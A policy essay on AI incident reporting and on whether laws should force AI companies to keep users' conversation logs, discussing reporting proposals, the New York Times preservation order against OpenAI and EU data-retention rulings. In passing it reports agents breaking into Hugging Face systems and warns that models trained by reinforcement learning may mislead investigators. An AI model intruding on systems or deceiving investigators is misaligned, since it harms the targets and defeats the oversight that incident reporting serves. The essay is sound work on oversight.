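Comparing two incident databases gives an estimate of how many incidents both miss. Suppose one has 100 incidents from a certain year, another has 80, and 20 appear in both. The second contains 20% of the incidents in the first. If the two are compiled independently, the second presumably contains about 20% of all incidents, so the total is about 80 / 0.2 = 400. Together they list 160, so about 240 are missing. In reality, both draw on the same newspapers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Both also lack incidents that nobody connected with AI.

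A public entry with few details can still be very useful to another victim. If the bookkeeper's firm found three other cases of agents paying strangers, it would know to ask its software company about the model before blaming an employee.

A company can include logs in a confidential report because the report won't be public. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that it was unclear how the agreement worked in practice. Outsiders can't tell whether companies use such a channel or learn anything from it, and app makers and hospitals usually don't have access to it.

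In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons. The regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported promptly.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine incident reporting systems in safety-critical industries. The choices it examines include whether a regulator should receive the reports, whether to accept reports of near misses, and how to combine compulsory reports with voluntary ones. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, had already proposed combining compulsory, voluntary and public channels. This seems sensible for AI because the people who notice a harm are often not the people who have the logs.

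### GovAI's proposals

Zaheed Kara's policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), starts from the observation that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and voluntary disclosure. He makes seven recommendations for the US states and the EU:

| Recommendation | What it would change |
|---|---|
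| Include near misses | The Hugging Face intrusion would count without an injury |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | A model's release status would no longer matter |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | The developer could no longer decide whether anyone from outside looks |
| Make it easier to attribute agents | A victim could find out whose agent had attacked it |
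| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators would know which records to expect |
| Try out safe harbours | Early, candid reports would carry less legal risk |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | A report would lead to changes, including at other companies |

The recommendations depend on one another. An independent investigator who arrives after the developer has deleted the transcripts can do little, and a compulsory report about an agent nobody can identify will never reach the right developer. A good list of data to preserve would start with the items that were missing or disputed at Hugging Face: the time of each action, copies of the machines made before the clean-up, and a version of the model that an outsider can run under secure conditions.

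Near misses are the hardest to define. An agent that tries a wrong password and stops has arguably attempted a break-in, but a large developer may see thousands of such events a day. A workable rule could cover only an agent that gets past a security control or contacts an outside system that was off limits for its task. Without a limit like this, developers will either report everything or interpret the rule so narrowly that they report nothing.

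The proposals are also mostly about frontier developers. They would have helped Hugging Face, and they might have helped the patient if her question had reached Anthropic. They would do much less for someone harmed by a small model that a stranger downloaded.

### Reporting beyond the frontier

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo addressed to New York, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that incident reporting should also cover models below the frontier. They consider a threshold based on computing power a poor measure of an agent's risk, and would instead look at how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has. A small model with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a large one that only answers questions.

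Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available local models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm using a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, the model would be far below California's threshold for frontier developers, and the EU would not presume that it had systemic risk. Unless the AI Office had designated the model anyway, no developer would have to report the attack under either law.

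Developers can't observe incidents involving open-weight models, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain, including the platform that distributes the model, the company that hosts it, the maker of the agent software and the business that uses it. They also want reporting standards and an independent system, because companies have conflicts of interest and the RAISE Act gives some of them a reason to avoid reporting. They warn that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead investigators, and that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to minimise this problem.

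Criminals would still not report themselves under a supply-chain reporting duty. The duty would help in ordinary cases, where a shared record could connect single odd events at many companies and show that the companies all used the same derivative model.

#### Cost and false reports

More channels mean more reports to check. If an office receives 10,000 a year and spends half an hour on each, checking them takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff. If 2% deserve an investigation and each takes one person three weeks, those 200 cases need another 13 people. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that investigating good reports takes more staff time than discarding bad ones. The EU's 36-person evaluation unit couldn't take on such work without giving up much of what it does now.

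Small companies would also find a long form burdensome. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting easier. The office could at first ask only for the date, the product, the harm and any request identifier, then ask for more details in the few cases it pursues. It should also ask the reporter to save the conversation immediately.

Some reports will be wrong or malicious. A competitor could invent an incident, or a user could blame the model for his own decision. Whoever receives a report can limit the damage by treating it as unproven until someone has checked it against a log. This is easier for a confidential office than for a public database, whose staff have to decide what to publish before anyone has seen the evidence.

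#### Trade secrets and liability

Developers worry that a detailed report could reveal how their systems work or teach attackers how to break in. SB 53 deals with this by exempting reports from public records requests. The state's reports to the legislature and governor must also leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken a developer's cybersecurity, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. This secrecy protects legitimate interests, but another company with the same fault may never hear about it. The office could share the type of failure and the fix without naming the developer.

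The fear of lawsuits is harder to remove. Lawyers may advise a company to say as little as possible, especially early on, when its first explanation could turn out to be wrong. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps with the regulator, but a victim's lawyer would still want to see the report when suing the company.

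IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes safe harbours to protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. If the protection is too broad, a careless developer could report an accident and escape responsibility for it. A narrower version could stop victims from using the report in court but leave the underlying logs available to them. The bookkeeper's firm could still prove how it lost its £9,000, and the software company would have less reason to keep quiet about the fault.

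## Whether the law should compel companies to keep conversations

Victims can use a company's logs only if the company still has them. A law could make AI companies keep every conversation for a fixed time, such as six months or a year. The argument for such a law has four premises:

1. Serious harms often come to light after the company has deleted its records.
2. The records would show what caused the harm.
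3. Nothing less intrusive would work nearly as well.
4. The companies bound by the duty can comply, and harmful users can't simply go elsewhere.

Even if all four are true, the benefit has to outweigh the harm to everyone whose conversations the companies would keep. Nearly all of these people have done nothing wrong and will never need the log.

### What the companies would be keeping

A year of someone's conversations might include a symptom they have hidden from their family, questions about a divorce, their employer's unpublished accounts and their doubts about their religion. Much of it concerns other people, such as the spouse in the divorce, who never agreed to have it recorded. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An investigator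 might need these conversations after a death, but they are also among those people most want to keep private. Conversations with a chatbot usually lack the legal confidentiality that protects what a patient tells a doctor.

The longer a company keeps conversations, the more a thief can take. A one-year log holds about 12 times as much text as a 30-day log. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. In 2024, hackers copied AT&T's records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers over about six months of 2022. They could not have taken those records if AT&T had deleted them after a year.

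Stored data also gets used for new purposes. In a submission to the European Commission, the digital rights group EFF (2025) describes how British local authorities used data collected under a law meant for serious crime to pursue truancy, littering and dog fouling. An Irish police officer used the country's retention system to get an ex-partner's phone records. A retention law for AI could restrict access to investigations of serious harm, but that restriction might not hold, since the British law was also meant for serious crime.

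People may also stop asking sensitive questions if they know that someone is keeping the answers. In 2008, soon after Germany began requiring telecoms companies to keep call and email records, the polling firm Forsa surveyed 1,002 people. About 52% said they probably would not use phone or email to contact a drug counsellor, psychotherapist or marriage counsellor because of the law, and 11% said they had already avoided using them at least once. Opponents of the law commissioned the survey, and respondents may not have acted as they said they would.

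Jonathon Penney (2016) measured behaviour instead, following monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects for 32 months, from well before Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance in June 2013 until well after them. After the revelations, views fell by about 20%, and a rising trend became a falling one. Part of this change may reflect fading attention to terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier. The study also concerned government surveillance, which may frighten people more than a company's log does.

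Neither study involved chatbots. If 11% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal intent each week held back, that would be about 130,000 people. Whether they would be worse off depends on whether the chatbot would have helped them and whether they would talk to someone else.

### Harms that surface late

The best numbers on delay come from telecommunications. From 2006 to 2014, the EU's Data Retention Directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom. The European Commission's 2011 evaluation found that about 70% of the data authorities requested was no more than three months old when they first asked for it, and about 90% was no more than six months old. An exponential delay with a mean of 76 days fits both figures closely. That mean is somewhat longer than the 60 days assumed earlier for AI harms, and it implies that a 30-day log would have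 contained only about a third of the requested data.

*Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, still warn that companies routinely delete data before requests for it arrive. Delays have also occurred with AI, where OpenAI took about 11 months to disclose one upload by a misbehaving model.

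However, the police may have asked for five-month-old records partly because they knew the companies had them, so the requests don't show that they needed data that old. After Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the national retention law in 2010, the Max Planck Institute for criminal law compared the share of crimes the police solved before and after the ruling. It found no sign that losing the retained data had reduced that share. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, likewise argues that there is too little evidence that retention makes investigations much more successful.

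However, an overall clearance rate could easily hide a real effect on a small group of crimes. The effect may also be larger for chatbots, because the conversation is often the harmful event itself. Bad advice about medication, unlike a burglary, may leave no evidence except the text. The first premise is probably true for a substantial minority of AI harms, although the telecoms figures are only a rough guide to how many.

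### What the records can prove

The Hugging Face inquiry is the best evidence for the second premise, because almost nothing except the agents' transcripts made their motives clear. An ordinary chat log contains less than those transcripts and may omit the model's reasoning. It also can't show whether the man who stopped taking his medication would have stopped anyway. But it would show whether the chatbot told him to stop, which is what his family would most want to know.

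Keeping conversations also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the relevant ones. The longest public dispute over AI logs shows how hard finding them can be.

#### The ChatGPT preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of articles to train its models. The Times and other publishers wanted users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. In January 2025, they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting any of them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) refused at first, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not told her whether it would. On May 13, she ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

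According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero data retention. Businesses with the right contract, such as banks, therefore kept their confidentiality, but people using the consumer versions lost it even for sensitive conversations they had deleted, such as one about an illness.

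OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users and went far beyond what the case required. Wang replied that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, as Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The same inference applies to other kinds of misuse. If wrongdoers delete more of their chats than other users do, the remaining chats will understate misuse.

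OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data, which covered hundreds of millions of people, ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI keeps what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also continues to preserve logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers named.

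OpenAI and the publishers also fought over which conversations the publishers could see. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over a de-identified sample of 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. That sample could not include new chats from the summer of 2025, so the preservation order could add to it only by saving older chats that users deleted that summer.

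OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant to the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. The publishers called the privacy concern a pretext. Wang decided that removing personal details and restricting access protected users enough, and Stein agreed in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copying protected text.

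OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the first copy of the sample, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions five weeks later.

In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs when it already had a searchable set of 78 million de-identified conversations. They also say it compressed tens of billions of chats in a way that made them unsearchable, and deleted billions more after the lawsuit began. According to their motion, OpenAI also lost more than a million of the 20 million chats chosen for the sample because it kept deleting them while the preservation order was in force.

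OpenAI denies obstructing the case. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

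The publishers had a harder task than most victims would, because they were looking for a pattern in everyone's conversations. The man with depression knows his own account and roughly when he used it, so a company could find his chats in minutes if it still had them. The second premise is therefore fairly strong when someone can identify the account, and much weaker when investigators have to search the whole archive.

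### Less intrusive alternatives

Supporters of universal retention can point to cases where every milder measure fails. For example, the chats of the man with depression would be lost if he had deleted them, no classifier had flagged them and he had complained too late for a freeze. Safety researchers similarly worry about losing records of new kinds of misaligned behaviour, which classifiers are likely to miss.

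But the milder measures cover many of the other cases. In the earlier example, keeping logs for 30 days, and flagged records for longer, preserved about 70% of the relevant logs. If the user or the deployer had a copy in half of the remaining cases, about 15% of all cases would have no text at all. Researchers studying a pattern can also work from a random sample with names removed. The court in the ChatGPT case accepted de-identified conversations for much the same purpose.

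Requiring companies to keep every conversation would therefore help with a minority of harms but reduce everyone's privacy. European courts and legislators have been dealing with a very similar trade-off for 20 years.

#### Storage limitation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose (data minimisation), and may keep it in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Neither rule sets a number of days, so a company that keeps chats for 30 days to detect abuse has to explain why it needs 30. "An investigator might want them one day" is a poor explanation because it would justify keeping everything forever.

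A retention law would change this, because the GDPR lets companies process data to meet a legal obligation and limits the right to erasure in such cases. The law would still have to be proportionate. In 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow national laws to make hosting providers keep personal data generally and indiscriminately (*The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation*, 2020). That limit might also apply to AI companies that store users' chats, because they closely resemble hosting providers.

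#### The telecommunications precedent

The Data Retention Directive required companies to keep traffic data, location data and the identity of subscribers for six months to two years. It did not let them keep the content of calls or messages. It was meant to help the authorities investigate serious crime, including terrorism. Digital Rights Ireland, a small campaign group, challenged the directive in the Irish courts, and more than 11,000 people joined a separate case in Austria.

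The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Data Retention Directive in April 2014. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but concluded that the directive went further than strictly necessary. Even without the content of communications, the records could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships in detail (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid*, 2014). The directive covered everyone, including people with no connection to any crime. It did not require a court or independent body to approve access, gave no objective basis for choosing a retention period, and did too little to prevent abuse.

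Several countries kept similar national laws, and the Court has since ruled on many of them. Its 2020 judgments set out what a national law may require:

| Measure | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Keeping everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime | No |
| Keeping everyone's traffic and location data during a genuine, serious threat to national security | Yes, for a limited time and with independent review |
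| Keeping such data for certain groups of people or certain places, to fight serious crime | Yes, for a limited time and on objective, non-discriminatory grounds |
| Keeping the IP addresses from which people connect | Yes, for a limited time |
| Keeping users' civil identities | Yes, with no set limit |
| Freezing data that still exists once someone reasonably suspects a serious crime | Yes |

A short retention period does not make a general duty to keep data lawful. Germany's later law required companies to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, and the Court ruled against it in 2022.

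The Court of Justice of the European Union may become more permissive about data retention. In 2024, it allowed France to use retained IP addresses against online copyright infringement, as long as companies kept them strictly separate from other data. In September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed extending this reasoning to all traffic and location data. Companies would have to keep each category in a "genuinely watertight" compartment so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's life, according to the Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). He still advised the Court to reject several parts of the Belgian law in question, and his opinion is not binding.

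Governments remain divided. Most EU member states support new common rules, and Estonia argues that the targeted measures the Court prefers are impractical and don't meet investigators' needs. Slovakia thinks the law puts privacy ahead of the rights of crime victims. This objection is serious because a victim whose case fails for lack of evidence also loses a right. Germany's previous government preferred to freeze data only after a suspicion arose, but the current one has proposed storing IP addresses for three months, according to González Vidal and Mildebrath.

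Requiring companies to keep chatbot logs would be harder to defend than requiring them to keep any of these records, because the logs consist mostly of content. In 2014, the Court found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact, partly because it excluded content. A year later, in a case about transfers of data to the United States, the Court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates that essence. A retention law that left the text with the companies and required a court order for each request would be less extreme. But Szpunar's compartments would do little to justify it, because even though a company can store phone numbers apart from locations, a single message may contain a person's name, illness and employer.

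The third premise therefore fails for keeping the text of all conversations, at least in the EU. It is much stronger for basic records such as account details, IP addresses and the model version, which also take up less space and reveal less about users.

### Who can comply and who can leave

Large companies can afford the storage. A service with a million conversations a day, at 20 kilobytes each, produces 7.3 terabytes a year, which costs less than $400 a month to store at the price used earlier. Protecting, searching and redacting the archive costs far more, as OpenAI's millions of dollars suggest. A start-up with five employees would have to defend the same kind of archive without a security team.

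Businesses also object that a universal duty would end the zero data retention agreements that protect their clients' information. Microsoft argues that any retention duty in the planned EU rules for communications data should cover only basic subscriber information and traffic data that providers already hold. It also suggests possible exemptions for small companies and those that serve other businesses. Such exemptions are reasonable, but harmful users could move to the exempt companies.

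Open-weight models would be the largest gap in a law that compels companies to keep conversations. It could require a company that hosts Kimi K3 to keep logs, but it couldn't reach someone who runs a smaller model at home without recording anything. Requiring the developer to keep those logs would amount to banning open release, since the developer never receives the conversations. Developers of open models can fairly say that such a requirement would punish hospitals, researchers and small countries for the behaviour of a few criminals. If the law exempts these developers instead, people who want to avoid logging can download their models.

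Users can also switch to a provider abroad. A country can apply its law to any service offered to its residents, as China does for public AI services on the mainland, but it has little leverage over a small foreign host with no local staff or assets. Some providers would compete by promising not to keep logs. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* points out that retention duties conflict with the design of no-log VPNs, which hide a user's internet address and keep no record of what the user does. According to EFF, internet providers such as Tele2 erased customer identifiers in protest when Swedish enforcement authorities sought logs for routine copyright disputes.

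Displacement does not make the duty useless, however. Suppose a law extends retention from 30 days to 180, which raises the share of surviving logs from 39% to 95% under the earlier assumptions. If a fraction d of harmful users moves to systems with no logs, the share of harmful cases that still have a log is

0.95 × (1 − d).

This stays above 39% until about 59% of harmful users have left. Many criminals have so far stayed with hosted models despite the logs, including the group that used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. They presumably valued the model's abilities more than secrecy. People who cause harm by accident have even less reason to leave, and a misaligned agent's user may not know there is anything to hide.

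The calculation overstates the law's benefit by treating all harmful users alike. The most careful ones would leave first, and they may also be the most dangerous. Once they leave, the developer can no longer block their requests or close their accounts, so a law meant to preserve evidence could make harm harder to prevent. Legitimate users would leave too, just as many businesses refused Fable 5 over its 30-day rule.

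The fourth premise is therefore about half true. Large hosts can comply with a duty to keep conversations, which would catch most accidents and some misuse, but few determined attackers with a good enough alternative.

### Universal, targeted and after-incident retention

A law does not have to cover everyone. It could require companies to keep conversations only for certain users or systems, or only after someone reports an incident. These versions need different premises:

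| Type of duty | What the company keeps | Late discovery (1) | Useful records (2) | No milder alternative (3) | Compliance without displacement (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Everyone's conversations for a fixed time | Needed | Needed | Needed in full | Needed for nearly all providers and users |
| Targeted | Conversations in a defined high-risk group | Needed for that group | Needed for that group | Needed for that group | Needed for that group |
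| Freeze order | Existing records of a particular incident | Must be false in that case | Needed | Easy to meet | Only the company with the records has to comply |

Universal retention requires the strongest justification, but the argument supports it least. The third premise does not hold for ordinary conversations, and the fourth does not hold for the users whom investigators would most like to catch.

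Targeted retention is easier to justify if it targets uses of a system instead of types of people. An agent that can move money or delete databases can do serious damage, and its logs contain more commands than personal disclosures. A bookkeeper's firm would have little reason to object to a six-month record of the payments its agent made. The AI Act already takes this approach for high-risk systems, and California's employment rules do so for automated hiring.

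A law that requires companies to keep only certain conversations risks expanding to cover most of them. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, argue that Belgium's geographical retention is "targeted" only in name, because the government's criteria cover almost the whole country. This can happen even if no single criterion is very broad. If a law has six criteria and each independently covers 20% of users, together they cover 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. Categories can also grow over time. "Agents with access to tools" might be a narrow category when a parliament starts debating the law but include most AI products by the time it applies. A sensible law would make companies publish the share of conversations it covers, and would lapse if that share passed a set limit.

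An order to freeze records after an incident intrudes least on privacy, since it covers a few accounts and there is a specific reason to look at them. US law already lets the government require online services to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while it seeks a court order or warrant. Victims can't use that power, so they have to send a lawyer's letter and hope the company stops deleting records. A law could let anyone freeze their own conversations by reporting a harm, which raises few privacy problems because the privacy at stake is their own.

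A freeze works only if someone notices the problem before the records are deleted. If logs are kept for 30 days and problems take an average of 60 days to notice, a freeze comes in time in 39% of cases, and in none if the company stored nothing. The bookkeeper's firm, which found the missing £9,000 at the end of the quarter, would probably be too late to freeze the developer's log. It would be in time if the law also required the accounting program's maker to keep payment records for six months. Neither duty would help the man with depression unless he complained within 30 days of deleting his chats or had kept a copy. Saving his evidence would require companies to keep everyone else's deleted conversations too, which would not be justified.
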